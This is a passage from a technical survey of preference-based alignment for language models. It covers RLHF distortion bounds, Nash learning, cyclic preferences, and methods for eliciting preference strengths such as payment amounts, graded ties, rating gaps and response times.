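| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

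Adding C moves the reward model's highest score from A to B, although nobody has changed their mind. The survey treats this as a practical concern because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Procaccia and colleagues have proposed giving less weight to outputs with many close neighbours, but developers must then decide how to measure closeness.

Real reward models share parameters across outputs, so they can misrank two answers even when every voter agrees on their order. Ge and colleagues construct six answers with two features each and fit a reward that is a weighted sum of the features. Every voter prefers one answer to another very similar one, yet the fitted reward ranks the other higher. Correcting the order of two such similar answers would hardly lower the loss, and the weights that best fit the larger differences favour the wrong one. The paper's theorem covers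 the logistic loss and most other convex losses.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz and colleagues also use distortion to measure the damage, but for a single prompt and many users instead of many prompts and one judge. They take the worst case over possible populations of users. All users have utilities between 0 and 1 and follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same τ. The number of users grows without limit, but each may answer only one comparison.

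Their lower bound uses a population much like the one above. The minority values one output at 1 and all others at 0. The majority values that output at 0 and all others at 0.1. With 1/τ = 5 and a minority of 19.9%, every pair of outputs splits the population's answers exactly evenly. The data are then pure coin tosses, and no method can tell which output is the special one. Its average utility is 0.199, against 0.080 for each of the others, so with many outputs to guess from, almost any choice loses a factor of 2.5. As the majority's 0.1 shrinks towards zero, the factor approaches

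(1/2τ) · (1 + e^(−1/τ)) / (1 − e^(−1/τ)).

This bound is 2.53 at 1/τ = 5 and close to half of 1/τ when 1/τ is large. It is the ratio of two slopes of the logistic curve. At 1/τ = 5, a tiny gap in utility moves a user's win rate by 1.25 per unit, while a gap of 1 moves it by 0.49. Mild preferences can therefore count about 2.5 times as much, relative to their size, as the strongest ones. The curve is straighter when users are more erratic, and at 1/τ = 1 the bound is 1.08.

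Wang and colleagues' impossibility result for noisy judges relied on an unknown link function, but here the developer may know the function exactly. The essential condition is that each user answers only once. If users answer several times, a method might find the special output through patterns within each person's answers. The bound then covers only methods, such as RLHF, that rarely choose an output that loses to every other by majority vote.

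### Nash learning from human feedback

Another is Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed as an alternative to fitting scores. Training becomes a game between two policies. Each generates an output, and its payoff is the probability that people prefer that output to the other policy's. The method looks for an equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy the KL limit allows. In practice, the policy trains against versions of itself.

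Gölz and colleagues prove that this method's distortion never exceeds the unavoidable 2.53. Let ū be average utility across users. Because of the two slopes, any outputs x and y satisfy

P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ 1.25 ū(x) − 0.49 ū(y).

Averaging over the outputs of two policies gives the same inequality for the policies. If x comes from the Nash policy and y from the policy with the highest average utility, the left side is at least zero, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most 1.25/0.49, or about 2.55, times the Nash policy's.

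RLHF has no such guarantee. Without a KL limit, it chooses the output with the highest Borda count, and its worst-case distortion at 1/τ = 5 is between about 3.5 and 6.4 by the paper's formulas. A KL limit can make the distortion much worse, as a variant of the paper's example shows.

| Output | Utility for 97.5% of users | Utility for 2.5% of users | Average utility | Win rate against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
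| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.195 | 3.0% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.025 | 3.1% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.975 | – |

Suppose that the starting model gives A and B equally often and almost never gives C. The KL limit then mostly restricts the policy to A and B. Suppose also that C makes up at least 99.4% of the outputs that labelers see. Nearly all the evidence about A and B then comes from comparisons with C. B does slightly better than A in those comparisons, so the reward model scores B higher. RLHF therefore produces B almost every time, which yields about an eighth of A's average utility. Nash learning produces A, because A wins 71% of direct comparisons with B.

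In the version that Gölz and colleagues analyse, the loss grows exponentially with 1/τ and is about 220-fold at 1/τ = 10. But this result depends on labelers comparing outputs very unlike those of the starting model. Developers often take the outputs from the starting model itself, and the paper does not establish RLHF's distortion in that case.

| Result | Distortion at 1/τ = 5 | What drives it |
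|---|---|---|
| Any method | At least 2.5 in the worst case | One comparison per user and many outputs |
| Nash learning | At most 2.5 | Holds for any KL limit and any way of choosing pairs |
| RLHF without a KL limit | Worst case between 3.5 and 6.4 | Labelers see independently drawn outputs |
| RLHF with a KL limit | Worst case grows exponentially with 1/τ | Labelers mostly see outputs that the starting model rarely gives |
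| RLHF with a KL limit and correlated pairs | No upper limit | Some outputs meet particular opponents more often than others |

DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this setting. The analysis also applies to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, and Gölz and colleagues warn that such sampling can affect which model ranks first.

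Nash learning limits the loss but doesn't remove it. When there are only two outputs, the Nash policy always gives the one that wins more often, as RLHF without a penalty would. In the opening example, A wins 53% of comparisons, so both methods always give A.

### Evidence of circular preferences

So far every user has had a latent utility, which rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported an experiment in which people did something close to this. He used five gambles, each with slightly better odds and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. Between neighbouring gambles, several participants usually chose the larger prize, but between the first and the last they usually chose the better odds. Tversky had selected the participants for showing signs of this pattern, so the experiment shows that cycles occur but not how common they are.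 In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that much of the apparent evidence for cycles could come from people switching between several consistent rankings.

A group can have circular preferences even if all its members are consistent. Suppose a third of users rank three outputs A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A reward model fitted to these preferences gives all three outputs the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair.

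*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that under several random models of labelers' preferences, the chance of at least one such cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. But a cycle among mediocre responses does no harm if some other response beats them all.

Recent data on language models provide only indirect evidence about people. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers on honesty, helpfulness and other criteria. One answer might beat a second on honesty, the second might beat a third on helpfulness, and the third might beat the first on one of the criteria. The test sets contained 216 to 363 cycles. Because the researchers chose the criterion for each comparison, the cycles show what could happen if labelers changed criteria, not that they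 do. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines language models' own choices, which can also form cycles over repeated comparisons. It suggests that these cycles may come from a mixture of consistent orders. This matters for RLHF wherever AI systems supply the judgements.

A better-designed score would not solve the problem. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (Makhijani and Ugander, 2018) proves that no parametric model with a concave log-likelihood can represent intransitive preferences. Concavity makes a model easy to fit because any peak of the likelihood is then the highest one. The paper instead proposes a majority vote among several utility models. Three models are enough to reproduce any set of win rates among three options.

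### The von Neumann winner as a game

If preferences run in circles, there may be no best output, but there is always a von Neumann winner, the kind of policy that Nash learning seeks. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 80% of the time. Any policy that always gives the same output loses to one that always gives a different output. A policy that gives A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time wins half its comparisons against each of them, and therefore against any mixture. Near-copies are also less of a problem. In the earlier paraphrase example, A beats both B and C, so the von Neumann winner is A whether or not C is present.

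Wang and colleagues show how to find such a policy when actions have uncertain results. They make two copies of the environment and give each player control of one. Neither player sees the other's copy, and the players interact only through the judge's comparison of the two finished trajectories. In any equilibrium of this game, each player's policy is a von Neumann winner of the original problem.

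If the judge looks only at the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is at the end, ordinary learning algorithms can play the game:

1. Each player runs an algorithm designed for rewards that can change arbitrarily between episodes, because its opponent keeps changing.
2. Both players complete an episode, and the judge compares the two final states.
3. The winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser receives 0.
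4. Both players update their policies and start a new episode.

With S states, A actions and H steps, the game takes about H³S²A/ε² episodes, with one comparison each, to come within ε of a von Neumann winner. That is S times as many episodes as learning from true rewards. But in the earlier problem with 20 states, five actions and ten steps, it takes only about a thirteenth as many comparisons as the preference-to-reward interface, ignoring constants and logarithms. It also requires no link function and no measurement of the size of a gap.

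The saving comes from an easier target, because ε now measures a shortfall in win rate instead of reward. An answer that is slightly better most of the time and disastrous otherwise can be a von Neumann winner. Replacing reward with win rate therefore hides the difficulty without solving it when a developer has reason to care how much better or worse an answer is. This objection doesn't apply if no latent utility exists, because preferences then have no magnitudes for the win rate to leave out.

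### Optimising a preference without a function

Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, apply a similar idea to the numerical settings discussed earlier, such as the noise behind a generated image. They optimise using the judge's preference relation alone, without assuming that a particular function lies behind it. One of their examples compares three functions of a point's distance from the origin: the distance itself, a logarithm of it, and a function with a jump. All three give the same comparisons, but a guarantee about the remaining error in the function's value would depend on which function the researcher had chosen.

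Their measure of error, the level-set optimality gap, avoids this choice. It is the shortest distance to an optimal point from any point that the judge considers exactly as good as x. Rescaling or bending the function does not change it. The method replaces the gradient with the direction that leads most directly out of this set of equally good points. It finds that direction with about d·log(d/ε) comparisons by constructing d − 1 directions at right angles to it.

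If the relation is convex and meets certain regularity conditions, the method needs about dD²/ε² comparisons to bring the gap below ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of settings and D is the initial distance from the optimum. With d = 100, D = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about a million comparisons.

Scheinberg and Xiong require a judge who makes no errors. They exclude judges whose accuracy depends on how far apart two options are in value, because such a gap presupposes a function that assigns values. They also seek a point at least as good as every other, which may not exist if preferences run in circles. One person's preference relation can define an optimum without numbers, but it gives a developer no way to weigh that person's gain against someone else's loss.

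### Whether the average is the right target

Distortion counts as a loss only if average utility is the right goal. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) adopts this goal because a developer who wants to maximise total welfare with a single policy needs to know only the users' average utility. An older argument comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that if individuals and society all rank gambles in line with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

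Harsanyi's theorem does not supply the weights, but Gölz and colleagues in effect do, by putting every user on the same scale from 0 to 1 with the same τ. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the ratio of the gap to τ, so a user who answers ten times as consistently gives the same answers as one who cares ten times as much. In the opening example, the minority might prefer B by only 0.1 and have a τ of 0.02. Its members would still choose A 0.7% of the time, so the data would be the same, but B's average utility would be 0.015 instead of 0.15, and A would be the better choice. Ordinary comparisons cannot show which description is right, however many are collected.

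Some people would also reject the average even with perfect measurements. The survey compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a developer who cares about equality would choose the first response. One comparison per person doesn't provide enough information to make this choice either, because an indifferent population and one evenly split between strong opposing preferences both produce a 50% win rate. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a policy that reflects the sizes of the groups in the population. In the opening example, strict proportionality would mean giving A 85% of the time and B 15%.

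Developers can sometimes avoid the conflict by giving different users different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two responses, where half of users value only the first and half value only the second. Any single policy has an average utility of one half, while a policy that knows each user's type achieves 1. The paper's algorithm extends the Nash guarantee to many overlapping groups at once, still using one comparison per user. In a test with human ratings of four coffees and simulated comparisons, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Both figures are low, which suggests that real tastes can cause much less distortion than the worst case.

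Coffee is an easy case because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else. If users disagree about whether a chatbot should explain lock-picking to anybody, giving each group its preferred policy doesn't resolve the disagreement.

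## Asking people for more than a ranking

Comparisons leave out how much better one answer is than another. The obvious remedy is to ask people for scores, but RLHF developers have mostly avoided this because scores drift over time, differ from person to person and take effort to give. Scores are worth collecting only if they add more information about how much better an answer is than they add noise.

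### Controlled tests of scoring and comparing

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports that scores often contain much more noise per answer than comparisons. In principle, scores are at least as informative, since sorting them recovers the order.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They recruited 100 workers for each task and randomly assigned them to give numbers or to compare pairs. They turned the numbers into comparisons and checked both sets of answers against the correct answers, counting a tie as half an error. The last two tasks had no correct answer, so they measured error by how often workers disagreed.

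| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of an advertising tagline | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
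| Relevance of a search result | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing items produced fewer errors than scoring them on six of the seven tasks and was faster on all seven. People apparently don't compare two items by scoring each one and subtracting. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalysed six Mechanical Turk experiments and found stronger evidence of a difference between comparisons and scores on the more subjective tasks. But the difference may not be larger on those tasks, because the strength of the evidence also depends on the number of answers, which ranged from 388 to 1,000 per experiment.

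Turning scores into comparisons discards the sizes of the differences between items, which are the reason for collecting scores. Shah and colleagues therefore also estimated the items' values directly, using five random workers who gave comparisons and five who gave scores, and repeating the draw 100 times. For distances, the average squared error was 0.168 from comparisons and 0.330 from scores. For pitch, it was 0.444 and 0.508. Scores did very slightly better on spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), where scoring had added little noise. The result for distances may understate the accuracy of scores. The estimates from scores ranked the items barely better than chance, although the scores themselves had put only 20% of pairs in the wrong order, so a few wild guesses may have distorted the averages.

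Shah and colleagues also prove that with d items and n answers, the squared error is proportional to d/n for both methods. The better choice therefore depends on the noise in each answer and the range of the values, not on the number of answers. The table below compares the methods for a judge who perceives the gap between two outputs with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, and who reports either the winner or the perceived gap. The last column shows how much noisier the reported gap could be before a comparison became more informative.

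| True gap | Information in a comparison, relative to a reported gap | Noise at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 1.25σ |
| 1σ | 44% | 1.5σ |
| 2σ | 13% | 2.8σ |
| 3σ | 1.5% | 8.3σ |

Numerical ratings that are even slightly noisier than comparisons are worse for close pairs, but very rough ratings are still better than comparisons when the gap is large. A few large gaps can decide which policy has the higher average reward.

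### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers to put a monetary value on the gap between two answers. Five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with labelling experience, read pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They picked the better answer and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. For part of the data, they stated the value relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The dataset has more than 25,000 judgements. One labeller put the gap between a list of common data structures and a response containing only a spreadsheet error at 6.34. The gap between two accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family" was 0.13.

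The labelers reported anecdotally that stating an amount made each item take 6–10% longer. This is far less than the extra time in Shah and colleagues' tasks, probably because the labelers had already read and compared the answers.

To train on these amounts, Whitfill and Slocum replaced DPO's logistic loss with a squared error,

Σ (λΔ − w)²,

where w is the stated amount and Δ is the difference between the two answers in log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)]. This needs no link function, and errors that average out do no lasting harm, because the squared error is lowest at the average. In the earlier example of a citation worth 2.5 on average, a reward model fitted to comparisons valued it at only 1.1, whereas accurate amounts would give the correct average.

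On held-out pairs, the squared error between predicted gaps and stated amounts was 56% lower than with ordinary DPO. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that the amounts contain real information, since pure noise should have left the error about the same. That doesn't follow, because their method minimises this error and DPO does not. Suppose the amounts have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and DPO's gaps have a standard deviation of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.3 with the amounts. DPO's error is then 2.35. A model that had learned nothing and predicted a gap of zero for every pair would have an error of 1, which is 57% lower.

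A better test is whether the amounts predict trade-offs. A labeler who values one improvement at 5 and another at 1 should prefer a model that makes the first improvement once to a model that makes the second four times. The experiment with two models that differed on three prompts comes close to this test. Training on amounts favoured a model that the labeler liked at least as much as the other in 90% of the 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. In those cases, training on amounts favoured such a model 44 times and DPO did so 16 times. These counts add up to more than 48 because some labelers liked both models equally. This is good evidence that the amounts reflect how much labelers value each improvement, but the same labelers gave the amounts and the overall verdicts, so they may have tried to be consistent. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several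 designs and expanded one that looked promising, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

Their second experiment used a reward model in place of people and trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Training on exact gaps raised the average reward by about 50% more than DPO did, and it had gained more after 2,000 steps than DPO had after 14,000. But DPO received only the sign of each gap, and the sign was always correct, so DPO had no inconsistent answers from which to infer the gaps' sizes. It would have been fairer to train DPO on choices from a simulated Bradley–Terry judge.

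The third experiment trained the same model on the human data.

| Measure | DPO | Training on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

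As the theory predicts, training on amounts lowers accuracy somewhat on style and raises it somewhat where more is at stake, but the evidence is thin. Both models are close to chance on the first measure, and the style figures are consistent with a sample of only nine pairs. Accuracy also depended on λ, rising to 65.0% for the second method when λ was changed from 0.1 to 0.01 and falling to 34.0% for both methods at 0.25. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so its result amounts to about ten additional wins, which could be chance.

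The amounts may be too high because nobody paid them. A 2020 meta-analysis by Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt found that people overstate what they would pay by about 21% on average. Uniform exaggeration would be harmless, but the ranking of models could change if people exaggerate more on some topics than on others.

To put five labelers on one scale, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. This removes differences in wealth and generosity, but it can also remove real differences in stakes. If one labeler got mostly medical questions and another mostly style questions, a typical gap would count equally for both. Assigning prompts at random would reduce this problem. On a small shared set, the labelers agreed only about 67% of the time, slightly less often than InstructGPT's labelers.

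### Grades and ties

Labelers find it easier to say "slightly better" or "much better" than to name an amount, and these grades can make large gaps measurable. Suppose a Bradley–Terry judge with τ = 1 says "much better" whenever the perceived gap exceeds 5.5. The judge will say it 38% of the time when the true gap is 5 and 62% of the time when it is 6. Telling these gaps apart takes about 45 such answers, compared with 2,700 ordinary comparisons. This works only if "much better" means the same thing on every prompt.

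Developers don't always use the grades they collect. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), labelers for Meta's Llama 3 chose among four grades, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Meta then treated the top two grades as equal and discarded the rest.

Liu, Pan and colleagues instead turn each grade into a number Z between 0 and 1 and use it in the logistic loss:

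−Z log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − Z) log σ(r(B) − r(A)).

A label counts as 1 if the labeler prefers A, 0 if they prefer B, and 0.5 for a tie. The average label across labelers is assumed to equal the share of people who prefer A. If that share is 80%, a label that doesn't allow ties has a variance of 0.16. Labels that allow ties can have the same average with 40% ties and 60% wins for A, which reduces the variance to 0.06 and makes each label worth almost three ordinary ones for estimating the share.

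Their experiments trained two small reward models on labels simulated by a much larger one and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark.

| Labels | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Ties allowed | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

On pairs like those in the training data, the improvement was about half a percentage point or less. The simulated labels also met the assumption by construction, whereas human labelers would have to estimate how many other people share their view.

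Ties seem to help a model learn the size of the gap between two responses more than their order. In a second experiment with 32,768 pairs, a Gemma model trained without ties put 94% of held-out pairs in the right order, but it exaggerated the gaps so much that its average log loss was 6.5, compared with 0.69 for predicting even odds on every pair. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, the loss fell to 0.60, while accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

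These grades still don't measure importance. In the earlier example, correcting a spelling mistake and correcting dangerous health advice would both get a grade close to 1. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that graded and ordinary labels have the same expected loss under their assumption, so both lead to the same reward model with unlimited data.

The percentages assigned to the verbal labels are also arbitrary. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* defines "slightly better" as a preference shared by 75% of people in its suggested instructions, but uses 80% in its experiments and 60% in its conference summary. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these percentages correspond to reward gaps of 1.1τ, 1.4τ and 0.4τ.

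Zhao and colleagues suggest a cruder use of ties, in which labelers call every pair a tie unless one answer is significantly better. Small stylistic wins then can't outweigh a serious error. They add that this suits only tasks where a coarse measure of success is enough, because all the remaining wins count equally.

### Rating gaps in DPO

Some datasets contain both a ranking and a rating for each answer. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, propose ways to use the two together. With ĝ as the rating gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, their first loss is

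−Σ log σ(λΔ − (λ/ν)ĝ),

where a smaller ν means more trust in the ratings. The rating gap acts as a handicap: if the ratings put the preferred answer far ahead, the policy has to favour it strongly before the loss becomes small. In the ideal case, the policy is proportional to π₀ exp(r/λ + r̂/ν), where r̂ is the rating. If the ratings are exactly right, adding them has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty.

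A second loss treats ratings as separate, noisy measurements of the same gap:

Σ [−log σ(λΔ) + (ĝ − λΔ)²/(2s²)].

The first term is the DPO loss, and s² is the variance of the rating gaps. If a pair is isolated from the others and the judge compares it only once, DPO alone has no finite best gap. With s = 1, the combined loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.2 when the rating gap is 1, and at almost exactly 6 when the rating gap is 6. The rankings and ratings can also come from different pairs.

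Ratings help in theory because they don't saturate. In the standard guarantee for DPO, the number of comparisons required grows in proportion to e^(4R), where R is the largest possible reward. Viano and colleagues prove that rating gaps remove this exponential factor if they are sufficiently close to the latent utility gaps behind the rankings. A gap of 2 points therefore has to mean about the same on every prompt. In the first loss, a developer can tune ν to correct the overall scale of the ratings, but not a scale that changes between prompts. In the second, s sets only how much weight the ratings get, so the developer has to put them on the right scale beforehand.

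In their experiments with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the first loss had the highest average win rate against the starting models and the second came next, ahead of DPO and a method that used only ratings. The derivation of the second loss assumes that rankings and ratings err independently. That assumption fails in the binarised version of UltraFeedback, which Viano and colleagues give as an example of reliable ratings, because GPT-4's ratings determine which answer counts as preferred.

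### Response times

A labeler's hesitation may also reveal the size of a gap, at no extra effort. Psychologists often describe a choice as a drift-diffusion process, in which evidence accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches a barrier at a or −a. If the average drift equals the utility gap g and the fluctuations have unit variance, then

P(A ≻ B) = 1/(1 + e^(−2ag)),  average time = tanh(ag) · a/g.

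The choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with τ = 1/(2a). If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(ag). Dividing this by the average time gives g/a, because the saturating factor tanh(ag) cancels. At τ = 1, the win rate rises only from 99.3% to 99.8% as the gap g grows from 5 to 6, but the average decision time falls by 16%. About 130 timed answers could distinguish the two gaps.

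In 2024 Shen Li and colleagues used this model to combine choices with response times and found that including the times sped up learning, especially when preferences were strong. Their data came from simple choices about food. Labelers comparing chatbot answers spend most of their time reading, and variation in reading time could hide a difference of a fraction of a second in decision time. A fast choice also may not indicate a strong preference, because a labeler may spot a spelling mistake at once but need several minutes to find a wrong dose.

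### A few scores among many rankings

Scoring everything may be unnecessary. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, study elections in which every voter ranks m candidates and also states the value of a few of them. They prove that on the order of log² m values per voter are enough to keep distortion below a constant, however many candidates there are. Zhao and colleagues apply the result to post-training, again with prompts as voters and capabilities as candidates. A simple version works as follows:

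1. For each prompt, the judge ranks the m options and scores the best one.
2. The algorithm sets thresholds at a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of that score, until it reaches 1/m or less.
3. For each threshold, it finds the last option in the ranking that still reaches it. Asking for the score of the middle option rules out half the list, so each search takes about log₂ m scores.
4. It credits the best option with its full score and every other option with the highest threshold that the option reaches, or with zero if it reaches none.
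5. It adds up the credits over all prompts and picks the option with the highest total.

For each prompt, the algorithm credits an option with at least half its true score, unless that score is below 1/m of the prompt's best score, in which case the algorithm ignores it. For any one option, the ignored scores add up to less than 1/m of the sum of all the prompts' best scores. The winner's credited total is at least 1/m of that sum, because the algorithm credits every best score in full and the winner's credited total is at least the average across options. The best possible total is therefore at most three times the winner's total. The same argument works if the model can sort prompts into categories and choose an option for each category.

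With 100 options, this takes about 50 scores per prompt, half as many as scoring everything. With 10,000 options, it takes about 200. For the four to nine outputs that InstructGPT's labelers ranked, it saves little or nothing. *Every Bit Helps* (Ebadian and Shah, 2025) is more useful for small budgets. It shows that with m options, a fixed number k of scores per voter can reduce distortion to the order of m^(1/k), which is the best possible. Ignoring constants, distortion with 100 options is 100 for one score, 10 for two and about 5 for three. Even one score can reveal differences in stakes. In Zhao and colleagues' worst case for exact rankings, the top option's score would show which prompts matter.

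Amanatidis and colleagues don't require each voter's values to have the same total, and their guarantee still holds if every answer is off by up to a constant factor. But the values must have a meaningful zero and a common scale across voters. A labeler who gives 8 out of 10 both to the best advice in a medical emergency and to the best synonym for "happy" could be wrong about their relative value by a factor of a thousand. Labelers can instead answer questions such as "Is A at least twice as good as B?" That version assumes equal totals, because ratios within one prompt don't show how important that prompt is compared with others. Zhao and colleagues call a small amount of scored data perhaps the most promising remedy, but leave open how to calibrate it.

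### Automatic checks and rubrics

For some tasks, a program can supply the score by running tests on code, checking a formal proof or comparing a final answer with the right one. Zhao and colleagues credit such rewards with the largest recent advances in reasoning. The score is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, a convention that fixes how much better one answer is than another. Two correct answers get the same score, so the reward gives the model no reason to avoid backtracking. In the simulated comparisons described earlier, by contrast, the annotator usually preferred the direct answer.

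Training can still discard the size of numerical rewards. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, generates several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If half the answers to one prompt score 10 and the other half 0, the results are 1 and −1. A second prompt whose answers are split evenly between 0.1 and 0 gives the same results, so the first prompt counts no more than the second, as with exact comparisons. Leaving out the division preserves the difference in size.

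Where no program can check an answer, experts can write a rubric and a language model can decide which criteria the answer meets. In HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical conversations, physicians weighted the criteria from −10 to 10 points. The weights make their judgements about trade-offs within a conversation explicit, so other physicians can examine and dispute them. However, HealthBench divides each total by the maximum for that conversation, which gives every prompt its own scale. Suppose one rubric gives 10 points for recognising an emergency and 2 for clear writing, while another gives 2 points for clear writing and nothing else. An answer that misses the emergency loses 83% of the available points under the first rubric, but an unclear answer loses 100% under the second. A developer who used such scores as rewards could keep the physicians' weights by adding up the raw points,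 provided that a point means the same in every rubric.
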